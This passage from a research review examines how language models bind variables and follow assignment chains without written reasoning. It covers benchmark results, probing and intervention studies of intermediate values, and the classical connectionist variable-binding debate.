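| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 98% | 83.5% | 54% | 41.5% | 32% | 3.1 |
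| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 94% | 94% | 69% | 48% | 34% | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 50% | 41% | 29% | 30% | 36% | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 78% | 47% | 28% | 28% | 38% | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 81% | 49% | 32% | 28% | 28% | 2.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 85% | 54% | 36% | 37% | 32% | 2.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 98% | 94% | 62% | 39% | 34% | 3.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 100% | 96% | 69% | 46% | 36% | 3.6 |
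| OLMo-3-7B | 32 | 95% | 69% | 38% | 41% | 36% | 2.6 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 64 | 99% | 68% | 43% | 39% | 34% | 2.6 |

The median reach is 2.2. At depth 1, where a single lookup is enough, every model scores at least 98%. At depth 6, every model scores within six percentage points of chance, about as much as random guessing would vary over 200 programs.

Within a family, larger models generally follow longer chains, but more layers don't reliably help. OLMo-3-32B has twice as many layers as OLMo-3-7B but follows chains of the same length. Qwen3-14B matches Gemma-3-27B with 22 fewer layers. All of these models follow much shorter chains than their layers would allow in theory, even at one hop per layer.

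Jin and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model with 292 billion parameters and 43 layers. It has a reach of 4.0. Its accuracy falls to 42% at depth 6 and 38% at depth 8, based on 100 programs at each depth.

In these programs, each additional step in depth adds three lines, so programs with deeper chains are longer. But the extra length is unlikely to be the main problem, because in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model did well on much longer sequences of assignments when there were no references to follow.

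The survey measures what the models do by default. Jin and colleagues also trained a LoRA, a small addition to a model's weights, at a single layer of Qwen3-8B and kept the original weights frozen. With the LoRA, the model followed much deeper chains, so a model's layers may be able to follow longer chains than the model does by default.

### Looped models

Jin and colleagues tested three pretrained looped models, which can rerun their layers with the same weights. Ouro-1.4B has 24 layers and Ouro-2.6B has 48, and both were trained with four loops. Huginn repeats a block of four layers and was trained with 32 repetitions on average.

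| Loops | Reach of Ouro-1.4B | Reach of Ouro-2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

After one loop, Ouro-1.4B scores 43% at depth 1. The second loop raises this to 99%, and the third brings accuracy at depth 2 to 89%. Further loops barely improve accuracy. At depth 4, accuracy stays within ten points of chance through ten loops, or 240 layer applications.

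Huginn's reach is 1.4 to 1.6 whether it repeats its block 8, 16 or 32 times. ALBERT, the looped model that Zhang and colleagues trained on LEGO, did learn to use extra passes for deeper chains. Repeating layers therefore makes longer computations possible, but ordinary pretraining apparently doesn't teach a model to continue the same chain from one loop to the next.

The limit also appears outside code. Jin and colleagues wrote prompts containing facts about fictional people, places and organizations, and asked questions that combine them. The prompts included every fact needed, so the models didn't have to recall any. Ouro-1.4B answered 82% of two-hop questions correctly after four loops, but never more than 56% of three-hop questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which isn't looped, scored 65% and 48%.

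### How the test affects the score

Results from different experiments are comparable only if they use the same number of chains. Suppose a model finds the answer in a share $p$ of programs and otherwise guesses among the root values of $c$ chains. Its choice accuracy is then

$$p+\frac{1-p}{c}.$$

To reach 80% accuracy, a model has to find the answer in 70% of programs with three chains, but in only 60% with two. A third chain also adds lines to search. After four loops, Ouro-1.4B has a reach of 2.2 with three chains and about 2.5 with two. Huginn's tests used two chains, so its reach would probably be even shorter on the programs in the main survey.

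A stricter measure, exact accuracy, requires the correct root value to have the highest logit of all the tokens in the model's vocabulary. For Qwen3-8B without a LoRA, it gives these results:

| Chain depth | Two chains | Two chains, lines interleaved | Three chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.5% | 60% | 48.5% |
| 8 | 44.5% | 44% | 15.5% |
| 12 | 25.5% | 33% | 8% |
| 16 | 15.5% | 21.5% | 8% |
| 24 | 15.5% | 17% | Not tested |

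A model that always named one of the root values at random would score 50% with two chains and 33% with three. Qwen3-8B scores far below that on long programs, so it must often answer with something other than a root value. If it can't follow these chains and picks at random whenever it names a root value, multiplying its accuracy by the number of chains estimates how often it names one. The estimate is 89% for two chains of depth 8 (16 lines), but it drops to 51% for two chains of depth 12 and 46% for three chains of depth 8 (both 24 lines). Beyond a depth of about 8, exact accuracy therefore seems to depend more on program length than on how far the model can follow a chain.

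Solved examples in the prompt can correct this kind of error. Four examples raised Ouro's exact accuracy at depth 1 from 3% to 100%. Its reach still did not exceed 3.3, so the examples mainly taught it what an answer looks like.

Accuracy also depends on how the assignments are worded. At depth 5 with three chains, Qwen3-8B had an exact accuracy of 41% on assignments in JavaScript and 0% on English sentences such as "B means the same as A." Guessing among the root values would score 33%, so the model was clearly not answering the English version with a root value. Its 0% score is therefore no evidence about how well it follows references in English.

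Line order made less difference. In the example program, all the constants come first, then all the variables of depth 2, and so on. Interleaving the chains at random, while still defining each variable before its first use, changed the model's exact accuracy by at most 7.5 points. Line order mattered more once the model had a LoRA and could follow longer chains.

### Frontier models that answer immediately

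The largest commercial models are harder to test this way because their developers don't publish the weights, and outsiders usually can't compare logits. Outsiders can instead require the model to answer without writing any steps first.

Greenblatt's blog post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* mostly uses questions that depend on recalled facts, but one experiment puts every link in the prompt. For each hop, the prompt contains a table of all the possible answers, such as the winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics for each year. The model can then look up the result of one hop in the next table.

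Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions when the prompt repeated the problem and the tables. Without the tables, it was at or near chance on four-hop questions, so it must have been using them. Always guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time, so by the formula above, the model found the answer without guessing on at least about 74% of the four-hop questions. This is slightly more than the 70% that the survey requires with three chains.

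This suggests a reach of at least about 4, but the tasks are not equivalent. Each question names the relation for every hop, so the model can see how many hops to make and which table to use. In an assignment program, all hops look alike, and the model has to stop when it finds a constant. The tables also contain real facts, so the model could have recalled some links instead of looking them up. Greenblatt tested at most four hops, so the experiment doesn't show where the model would fail.

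Repeating the prompt can make the task easier, even though it doesn't give the model more layers. In a single copy with the tables first, the causal mask prevents the table tokens from attending to the question. In a second copy, the tables come after the first copy's question, so the model can use the question when processing them. The survey's models receive each program only once, with the query at the end.

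Tests like this are informative only if the model doesn't reason privately before it answers. With reasoning switched on, Opus 4.5 got more than 95% of the recalled-fact questions right at every number of hops, including four, where it was near chance without reasoning. Greenblatt counted any answer preceded by other text as wrong, except for fixed phrases like "the answer is".

Gemini 3 Pro doesn't let users switch reasoning off, so for the recalled-fact questions Greenblatt wrote the beginning of its reply, included 20 solved examples and rejected any response that contained reasoning. A limit of 20 tokens left little room for hidden steps. Greenblatt still estimated a slightly under 10% chance that these results greatly overestimate the model. The experiment with tables avoids this problem because it used only Opus 4.5.

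A blog post on a newer model, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can manage about four to five hops without written reasoning, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol about two to three. But at least one hop in each question requires a fairly rare fact, so a model could fail because it doesn't recall the fact, even if it could follow the same number of links in a prompt. The estimates show progress on a related skill, but they can't be used to work out how long an assignment chain either model can follow.

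The same post suggests that looping suits hidden reasoning, partly because it gives early layers several chances to retrieve facts. Assignment chains don't require recalling facts, so that advantage would not help with them, and the poor results of Ouro and Huginn are compatible with the idea.

### Benchmarks that allow longer answers

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark designed to test whether models can use very long inputs. One of its tasks, variable tracking, sets a variable X1 to a number, then adds assignments such as X2 = X1 and X3 = X2, scattered through irrelevant text. The model has to list every variable that stands for the number.

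This reverses the survey's task, in which the model is given a variable and must find its value. It also lets the model write several names. Once it has written X2, it can look for the line with X2 on the right-hand side and write X3 next. Each name is an intermediate step, so the number of layers no longer limits how long a chain the model can follow. The benchmark supplies the start of the answer to discourage explanations, but the model still traces the chain in the answer itself.

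The default settings, which *Expansion Span* (2024) gives as one chain and four hops, make the task easier still. RULER counts only assignments from one variable to another as hops, so the full chain has a depth of 5. With a single chain, every variable in the text belongs in the answer, so a model could list them all without following any references. Even with more chains, a model that listed every variable could get full marks, because the scoring checks only whether the correct names are present.

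Hsieh and colleagues did make the task harder for one model, Yi-34B, by adding hops and chains, and both changes lowered its score considerably. Extra hops lowered the score more as the text grew longer, while extra chains lowered it most beyond 128,000 tokens. Some of the model's errors were failures to follow the right chain, such as naming variables from another one, but it also made other kinds of errors, such as returning nothing or copying the solved example from the prompt. RULER's overall scores are even less informative about assignment chains because they average 13 tasks, most of which don't involve variables that refer to one another.

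StateBench, the four-tier benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, has problems with 2 to 16 variables and up to 64,000 assignments. In the hardest tier, the longest chain of dependent assignments has about 32,000 steps. Open models did no better than chance on this tier at any length, although they only had to choose among five possible final states.

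Four frontier models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, had to write out the final state themselves. Their accuracy collapsed on the two harder tiers, in which variables are updated from their own values or swap values with each other, once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The paper calls them reasoning models, so they may well have worked through intermediate steps before answering, in which case their results can't be compared directly with those of models that answer in one pass. The failures don't conflict with Opus 4.5's success on a few lookups, because they occurred on inputs roughly a hundred or more times as long as the survey's programs, with values that keep changing.

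In StateBench, accuracy also depends heavily on how a problem is presented. Each problem is written in six formats, including code, instructions for filling in a spreadsheet, and sentences like those in RULER. On problems where variables never change, small models were almost perfect with the RULER-style version and near chance with the spreadsheet version of the same sequences. For open models, the main results use each model's best format. The survey of thirteen models used only one style of program, so some of those models might follow longer chains if the same assignments were written differently.

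## Reading intermediate values: what probes and interventions can show

All variables in an assignment chain stand for the same value. If a researcher finds a 3 inside a model that is resolving c=b, b=a and a=3, it could be the value of any of them, or just a trace of the digit on the page. Arithmetic separates the values. In the problem below, b is 5 and a is 6, and neither number appears in the question:

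```
a=1+b, b=2+3; a=?
```

A language model can write b=5 before giving the answer a=6, or it can give the answer immediately. In either case, it might compute b internally before writing anything. Two recent papers look for such hidden values but differ on what a linear probe can establish.

### Sub-answers before and during written reasoning

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, studied nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Yi1.5, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Their problems come in five levels:

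| Level | Example | Calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a=1+b, b=2; a=? | 1 |
| 2 | a=2+3, b=1+a; b=? | 2 |
| 3 | a=1+b, b=2+3; a=? | 2 |
| 4 | a=1+b, b=2+3, c=4+5; a=? | 2, with c as a distractor |
| 5 | a=1+b, b=2+c, c=1+2; a=? | 3 |

The names, digits and signs vary, and every value is a single digit. Except at Level 2, the problems use variables before defining them, so the causal mask prevents the model from resolving *a* at its own equation.

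Three solved examples in the prompt show the model how to write out its reasoning. At Level 3 it writes a=1+b, b=2+3, b=5, a=1+b, a=1+5, a=6. All the models except the smallest solved at least 98% of the problems at every level this way.

Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every variable, token position and layer, with 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No calculation, such as 2+3, appeared in both sets. They considered a value to have been computed by the first position where a probe at any layer was more than 90% accurate.

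In Qwen2.5-7B at Level 3, the best probe on the question read *b* correctly 50.5% of the time and *a* correctly 17.9% of the time. Once the model was writing its reasoning, the best probes reached 100% for *b* and at least 97% for *a*. The other models showed the same pattern, with accuracies for *b* between 29% and 67% before the reasoning began. For *a*, the probes on five of the nine models scored exactly 17.8%, probably because they always guessed the most common digit. The order of the equations made little difference. At Level 2, where the model can resolve each variable as it reads, no probe on the question came close to 90% either.

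The researchers also used interchange interventions, in which they replaced the vectors for one equation, four layers at a time, with those from another problem and kept the written text unchanged. Replacing vectors in the question had little effect on the final answer, while replacing those in the later reasoning steps often changed it. When Qwen2.5-7B writes b=5, it relies on the copy of b=2+3 that it has just written, and hardly at all on the original equation. When it writes the 5 in a=1+5, it relies on the written b=5 instead of recalculating b.

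Kudo and colleagues conclude that models compute sub-answers while writing their reasoning. The interventions are good evidence about what the written values depend on. But the model restates each equation before solving it, so it could have computed b earlier and not used that value. The claim that it didn't compute b earlier rests mainly on the probes, but a probe accuracy of 50% is well above chance.

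When Kudo and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer immediately, without writing out steps, it still solved 77.8% of Level 3 problems, although no probe reached 90% at any position. The best probe for b before the answer scored 69.1%. To answer correctly, the model has to use both digits in b's equation, but the probes can't show whether it first combines them into b.

### Minimal pairs

Shalev Merin, an independent researcher, re-examined this evidence in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, a preprint dated November 2026. Merin first tested whether probes can find a digit copied from the question, which is simpler than a computed value.

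Suppose a word problem mentions 13 stickers. An experimenter makes ten copies of it, with 10, 11 and so on up to 19 stickers, and changes nothing else. Prompts that differ in a single token like this are called minimal pairs. The experimenter runs the model on all ten and saves the vector at the last token of each prompt. Any difference between these vectors must come from the changed digit. If $h_{q,d}$ is the vector for question $q$ with digit $d$, subtracting the average over the ten copies removes what they share:

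$$\tilde h_{q,d} = h_{q,d} - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{d'=0}^{9} h_{q,d'}$$

A linear probe is then trained to predict $d$ from $\tilde h_{q,d}$ on some questions and tested on others with different wording. If it succeeds on the new questions, the activations at the end of the prompt contain information about the digit in a form that is similar across questions.

Shalev Merin tested a minimal-pair probe with 77 questions in two standard models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, and two looped models, Ouro-1.4B and 2.6B. Guessing would score 10%. The minimal-pair probe scored 92 to 97% in Ouro-1.4B and averaged 79 to 88% in the other models. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, scored 12 to 27%. Training ordinary probes on about 45,000 questions raised their best score to 52%.

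The ordinary probe does badly because changing the question moves the vector much more than changing the digit does, and along the same directions. The minimal-pair probe has an advantage because it uses other versions of the same question. Since it needs those versions, it can show that the digit is present but can't read it from a single new prompt.

The problem is smaller when prompts have nearly identical wording. In bare additions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", an ordinary probe read digits from both numbers with 96 to 100% accuracy. But an ordinary probe can still miss a digit in short assignment problems. At the last prompt token of Kudo and colleagues' Level 3 problems, it read the first digit of b's equation only 59% of the time, while using minimal pairs made it possible to read the digit perfectly. The 90% rule would count that digit as absent even though it is certainly present.

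The same traces also make successful probes ambiguous. Minimal-pair tests on Ouro-1.4B could recover a number, or even a colour word, from an irrelevant sentence at least 96% of the time. If every part of the question leaves a trace, a probe that reads b=5 may be predicting the sum from traces of 2 and 3, even if the model never computed it.

### Three tests for a computed value

Shalev Merin's first test compares the accuracy of a linear probe on a model's internal vector with that of a linear classifier that receives the digits $d_1$ and $d_2$ directly. If the vector contains only separate traces of the two digits, it has the form $f(d_1)+g(d_2)$, and the probe cannot do better than the classifier. At Level 3, probes on Qwen2.5-7B beat the classifier by 12 to 38 percentage points before the model wrote any reasoning, so the model had already combined the digits in some way, though not necessarily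 by adding or subtracting them.

The second test changes the operation. The equations b=5+2 and b=5-2 contain the same digits, but a model that has computed b should represent 7 in one case and 3 in the other. An arbitrary mixture of the digits could make the sum and the difference equally readable in both. Shalev Merin measures how much of the variance in the vectors each of them explains, after removing the copies. $D_+$ is the lead of the sum in addition problems, $D_-$ is the lead of the difference in subtraction problems, and their average is

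$$I=\tfrac{1}{2}(D_+ + D_-).$$

A constant preference for sums or differences cancels out. A set of vectors passes only if both leads are positive and $I$ is at least 30% of the variance that the required value explains. None of 420 sets of synthetic vectors with mixtures but no computed value passed.

An earlier version of the test compared probe accuracies, and it failed when checked one token before the model wrote b, where the model must have been about to produce the value. Probes at that point could read the sum, the difference and four random functions of the digits almost perfectly, so high accuracy didn't show that the model had computed the particular function a probe was predicting. The version based on variance detected computed values one token before two models wrote them.

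On Level 3 problems, this version gave no clear result at any position before the written reasoning or the immediate answer. The vectors favoured the difference in both addition and subtraction problems. In the control experiment, they also favoured the difference three tokens before the model wrote b, so the result doesn't show that b was absent.

The third test checks whether the model uses the value. It is an interchange intervention that replaces only the directions that encode b with those from another problem, after removing any overlap with the directions that encode the copied digits. Skipping that removal can be very misleading. Shalev Merin shortened the written reasoning to b=5, a=6, and replaced b's directions at the end of b's equation in the question. The model wrote the other problem's b in 30% of pairs without the removal and 2% with it. Replacing only the copied digit's directions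 changed the written b in 96% of pairs, so most of the apparent evidence for an early b came from the digit.

Shalev Merin checked this test on recalled facts by asking Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country where a given city is located, which the model can answer without naming the country. Replacing the country's directions at the city's last token with another country's changed the answer to that other country's capital in 79% of pairs. At the last token of the prompt, a simple classifier could identify the country with 92 to 100% accuracy from layer 12 on. But replacing the whole vector there had no effect on the answer through layer 20, so the model did not use the country information at that position.

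### Replacing whole vectors

The third test can miss a value if it looks in the wrong directions, especially after the removal of overlapping ones. For immediate answers, Shalev Merin therefore replaced whole vectors, using pairs of problems like these:

```
original   a=2+b, b=3+1; a=?     b=4, a=6
partner    a=1+b, b=3+2; a=?     b=5, a=6
```

Both problems have the answer 6. If the model carries b forward from its equation, moving the partner's b into the original problem should make the model calculate 2+5 and answer 7, which is wrong for both problems.

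Five tokens, including the semicolon, the question mark and the equals sign of the answer, lie between b's equation and the token just before the answer digit. Shalev Merin replaced the vectors at all five, after every layer, in 1,000 pairs that differed in the first digit of b's equation and 1,000 that differed in the second. The answer changed to the predicted one in only 0.3% of the first group and 0.2% of the second. Replacing the vectors at the differing digit's token had that effect in 90% and 88%.

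In the problems it answers correctly, Qwen2.5-7B therefore doesn't carry b on its own through those five positions. Later positions draw on the digits at their original tokens, which affect the answer through layer 23 of 28. This supports Kudo and colleagues' conclusion about the sub-answer more directly than their probes do.

The two problems in each pair have the same answer, so the experiment could not detect whether the model carries the finished answer forward. Shalev Merin repeated it with pairs that shared the first equation but had different answers. Replacing the five vectors produced the partner's answer in about 8% of pairs. Shalev Merin had decided beforehand to count at least 10% as evidence of a carried value and an upper bound below 2% as evidence against one, so the result met neither criterion. A later analysis traced most of the effect to the equals sign just before the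 answer, which might carry either the answer itself or information about the digits.

It is also unclear whether the model ever computes b as a separate step. If it reads all the digits late, it could be computing b and then a in quick succession, or retrieving a memorized answer for that combination of three digits. When the model writes out its reasoning, the tests can't show whether it already had b. The re-test covers only one of the nine models and one of the five levels.

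Shalev Merin's results for Ouro-1.4B are similarly inconclusive. In word problems with the answer a+b−c, the intermediate sum a+b, which the model had not written out, passed the operation test just before the model wrote the last digit of its answer. The signal made up less than 1% of the remaining variance, and it could equally have been the finished answer with c added back. Replacing the signal changed the answer in about 4% of pairs, while replacing random directions changed it in 0.3%.

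### Judging evidence about assignment chains

A failed probe shows only that one kind of classifier, trained on a certain amount of data, could not read the value from the positions it examined. Probes failed to find a complete table of variables in Wu and colleagues' 12-layer model. A better test for such a table would run the model on copies of a program that differ only in one root value, and look for that digit at the end of each line.

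Other ways of reading a model's state can also miss a value. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) examines whether a model computes 9 on the way to answering 2+3*3. It first uses the logit lens, which converts each layer's vector into token scores as if it were the last layer's, and looks for 9 among the ten highest. It then trains a linear probe, because the model might represent 9 without giving it a high score.

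A successful probe shows that the vector contains enough information to predict the value. Plain assignment chains have no arithmetic operation to change, but changing a reference can test whether a probe decodes a variable's value or only traces of the digits in the program. In a program with a=3, d=7, b=a and c=b, changing b=a to b=d should change the prediction of a probe at c's line from 3 to 7 if the probe decodes the value of c. If it decodes only traces of both digits, its prediction would be a guess between them.

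Jin and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-8B to predict which chain a line belongs to. These probes largely meet this standard, because their labels depend on links that vary from program to program. Interventions are still needed to show that the model uses the information these probes recover. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that, in simple additions, probes could recover both the model's own answer and the correct one, which differ when the model makes a mistake.

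A successful swap is stronger evidence because it shows that later computation uses something in the replaced vector that differs between the two programs. Wu and colleagues compared programs that differed only in the root value, so their swaps don't show how the model chose which line to read. Swapping only some directions also requires checking that they don't encode something else, since b's directions also encoded the copied digit.

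If a swap at one position doesn't change the answer, that is weaker evidence, because another position may hold the same value. In Wu and colleagues' programs of depth 4, the signal disappears partway along the chain. Replacing the vectors at the third line, the fourth line and the query variable together would show whether they hold redundant copies. If the answer still didn't change, the value would probably be reaching the output by another route.

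An attention map shows which positions a head reads from, but not what it copies or whether the copy affects the answer. Jin and colleagues found that the effect of a line's attention to its parent line depends on the layer. They tested Qwen3-8B with the LoRA that lets it follow longer chains. Blocking this attention in layers 14 to 22 reduced accuracy on programs with two chains of depth 6, 8 or 12 to between 48 and 55%, about the level of guessing. Blocking it in layers 23 to 29 left accuracy at 98 to 100%.

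## The variable-binding critique of neural networks

Decades before anyone trained transformers on assignment programs, several philosophers and psychologists argued that neural networks either can't bind variables to values or do so only by imitating a conventional computer. They were criticizing connectionism, which explains the mind through networks of simple units with adjustable connections, and defending the classical view that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols. The dispute was about minds, but its main arguments concern what networks can represent and learn, so models that follow assignment chains are relevant to it.

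### Systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, start by observing that cognitive abilities come in groups, a property of thought they call systematicity. Any native English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had only memorized a phrase book might understand one but not the other, because its entries are independent of one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain systematicity by saying that the thoughts these two sentences express consist of the same parts in different roles.

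A network could instead have one unit for John as the lover and another for John as the loved. The ability to represent one would then be independent of the ability to represent the other. The equivalent in assignment programs would be a separate feature for each of the 260 letter–digit pairs. Such a network might be able to represent a=3, a=7 and d=3 but not d=7.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued that networks can't separate memory from program. A Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, gains memory from a longer tape while its program stays the same. A connectionist network gains memory only from extra units, which change its connections and therefore its computation. Transformers partly escape this objection because a longer input gives them more token positions, and the same weights process every position. But the number of layers stays fixed, and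 so does the number of sequential steps.

The critics did not object to using networks to explain how a brain implements classical symbols, but they thought such an explanation might constrain theories of cognition no more than biochemistry does. *Systematicity redux* presents the resulting dilemma: a network that fails to explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of cognition, and one that explains it by implementing structured mental symbols is no alternative to the classical view.

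Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had already tried many times to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. Other proposals for meeting the challenge followed, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether they succeeded.

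### Learning to copy

*Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) shifted the argument from what networks can represent to what they can learn. A computer's copy instruction works on whatever a register contains, including a string of bits the register has never held before. Marcus asked whether a network could learn such an operation from examples.

He trained networks with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units to reproduce strings of ten binary digits. A network trained on all 1,024 strings learned the task. Another was trained only on even numbers, which end in 0. When tested on odd numbers, it copied the first nine digits but ended its answer with 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or the number of hidden layers didn't help. Ending in 0 was consistent with the training data, but people who see similar examples expect the output to match the input.

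The failure follows from how backpropagation, the usual training method, adjusts connections. The change to the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,\delta_j\,a_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\delta_j$ the error signal at the receiving unit and $a_i$ the activity of the sending unit. If an input unit is always 0 during training, its outgoing weights never change. An output unit's error signal depends only on its own target, so nothing that one output unit learns about copying carries over to another.

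Marcus called the inputs that contain only feature values seen in training the "training space". He argued that feedforward networks and simple recurrent networks can't extend functions like copying beyond it. Training on more examples of the same kind doesn't help. A recurrent network that has learned to complete "an X is an X" for 999 words, each with its own unit, will still fail on a thousandth.

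Some networks do copy any input, but he classified them as implementations of symbol manipulation. One example is a network with a single input and a single output, which a control device moves along the string one digit at a time. The network makes the same predictions as a loop that copies each bit, and goes through the same intermediate states. A transformer resembles this network in one respect, because it also applies the same weights at every position.

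### The infant experiments

The argument assumes that people do generalize in this way. *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind* (2003), describes an experiment that he and three colleagues published in 1999. Seven-month-old infants listened to three-syllable sequences for two minutes. Some heard the pattern ABA, such as "ga na ga", and others heard ABB. All the infants then heard new syllables in both patterns. They looked longer at a flashing light when the sequence playing beside it broke the familiar pattern. Infants who had heard ABA, for instance, looked longer during "wo fe fe" than during "wo fe wo". Because the test syllables were new, Marcus concluded that the infants had learned a relation between variables.

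Seidenberg and Elman replied in *Science* the same year with a recurrent network. They first trained it to judge whether each syllable was the same as the one before it, then trained it on the infants' sequences. After this training, the network distinguished the two patterns in new syllables. Marcus objected that the training signal for the first stage came from a supervisor that compared any two syllables for sameness, which is itself a rule over variables. Other connectionists accepted that infants generalize powerfully but doubted that such experiments could show whether they use rules.

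Assignment programs avoid the problem with the supervisor. During training, Wu and colleagues' model receives the correct next token but no signal about which tokens match, so any built-in help with matching must come from the transformer itself.

### Addressable memory and tensor products

Gallistel and King (2009), in *Memory and the Computational Brain*, proposed that brains must have an addressable read/write memory, like the one in which an interpreter stores its variables. They considered variable binding an unsolved problem for neural networks, which lack such a memory. *Challenging Neuroscience to Explain Cognition* (2010) answers that digital computers are a specialized kind of neural network, and that the book never defines "neural network". Fodor and Pylyshyn had made a related point about the VAX, a computer of their time whose circuits are also a network of threshold-like elements.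 So the critique can apply only to networks that don't start out with such a memory and would have to learn to build one or do without it.

In 1990, Paul Smolensky published a method of binding that uses only vector arithmetic. It represents each variable by a vector $r_i$ and its value by a vector $f_i$, multiplies each pair to form a matrix called a tensor product, and adds the matrices:

$$T=\sum_i f_i\,r_i^{\top}$$

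If the variable vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, multiplying $T$ by one of them retrieves its value, since $T r_j = f_j$. Take a=3 and d=7, with these vectors:

$$r_a=\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix},\quad r_d=\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\-0.6\end{pmatrix},\quad f_3=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad f_7=\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

Binding produces a single matrix for both assignments:

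$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&1.6\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\\2.4&-1.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

To look up a, we multiply by $r_a$. The first entry is 2·0.6 + 1·0.8 = 2 and the second is 3·0.6 − 1·0.8 = 1, which gives (2, 1), the vector for 3. Multiplying by $r_d$ instead gives (1, 3), the vector for 7.

The multiplication is necessary because if we only added all four vectors, a=3 and d=7 would have the same sum as a=7 and d=3. With longer vectors, the method can also store references. For b=a, the value bound to b is the vector $r_a$. Unbinding b returns $r_a$, and a second unbinding with $r_a$ returns the 3, so each hop takes one multiplication.

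Fodor and McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts of a tensor product aren't present in it the way words are present in a sentence. In the example, no entry of the final matrix stands for a or for 3. They also argued that connectionists have to explain why minds must be systematic, not just show that a network can be. The second objection also matters for transformers, which learn to bind variables only under some training conditions.

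### Testing the models against the critique

The critics' arguments suggest four requirements for a network that binds variables:

- It represents variables separately from their values.
- It applies the same operation whatever the value is.
- It handles combinations of familiar variables and values that it has never seen.
- It handles variables and values that are themselves new.

Wu and colleagues' model largely meets the first requirement, since it keeps names and numbers in different parts of the residual stream, although those parts may not be fully independent. The addition model that Exoo and colleagues trained provides cleaner evidence, because by the time it adds two numbers, its representations of them contain almost no information about which variables they came from.

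The evidence on the second requirement is mixed. The lookup heads in the 12-layer model work for any letter and digit. The model needs several heads to do what an interpreter does with one instruction, but this is not a serious objection. A computer also uses a separate circuit to copy each bit of a number, and Marcus counts this as one operation because every circuit does the same thing. A bigger problem is that the model's method depends on where the answer appears in the program. The model often fails on short programs whose answer is on line 1, and an operation over variables should not depend on the line number.

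Pretrained models have a different problem, since most can follow only two or three assignments without writing out steps. Fodor and Pylyshyn would not automatically count this against the models. They argue that people know how to understand sentences of any length but run out of memory, and that pencil and paper often help. Written steps help language models in the same way. In Kudo and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B solved more two-step problems with written steps than without them. But extra loops barely increase the number of assignments that pretrained looped models can follow. If these models had a general procedure and lacked only the layers to run it, more loops should help.

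Both models generalized well to new combinations. The 12-layer model could use letter–digit pairs missing from its training data, and the addition model could use variables in positions it hadn't trained on. But the addition model kept failing on one variable long after it had learned to look up the others, which is the kind of item-by-item learning that Marcus described. Further training on other examples fixed the failure.

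### Binding by position

*Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) gives further evidence on new combinations. It studies a transformer with two encoder layers and two decoder layers, trained on short puzzles whose prompts define functions as well as values. A prompt might define A as red, B as blue and D as pink, and show that "B S D" produces pink, blue, pink. The model has to infer that S outputs its second argument, then its first, then its second again, so "A S B" should produce blue, red, blue.

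The model was 94% accurate on 2,000 new puzzles. Tang and colleagues isolated the circuit responsible by switching off attention heads. The circuit first replaces each colour in the function's example output with the position of the corresponding argument. This turns "pink, blue, pink" into "third, first, third", because S is the second token. It then links the new arguments to those positions, and finally outputs the colours in the stored order. The positions work like variables, and the same heads do this for every function. Changing the circuit's activations altered the model's output in predictable ways.

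This meets the second requirement more fully than the assignment model does, because the function is new information that the model applies to new arguments. It is a weaker test of the third requirement, because the test puzzles were new only as whole combinations. Individual functions or colour assignments could occur in both training and test puzzles, and all the symbols were familiar.

### New symbols

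None of these experiments tests the fourth requirement, because all their symbols occur in training. In Marcus's terms, even a pair held out of training, such as a=3, lies inside the training space. By contrast, his copying network failed on a digit it had never seen in that position, and the infants were tested on syllables they had not heard earlier in the experiment.

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, studied how transformers handle symbols absent from training. They proved that transformers can generalize to unseen symbols on tasks with a yes-or-no answer, but only with extremely large amounts of training data. For tasks whose answers depend on the symbols in the input, they found that transformers fail on unseen symbols as the embedding dimension (the length of the vector that represents each token) increases, so larger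 models do not necessarily do better.

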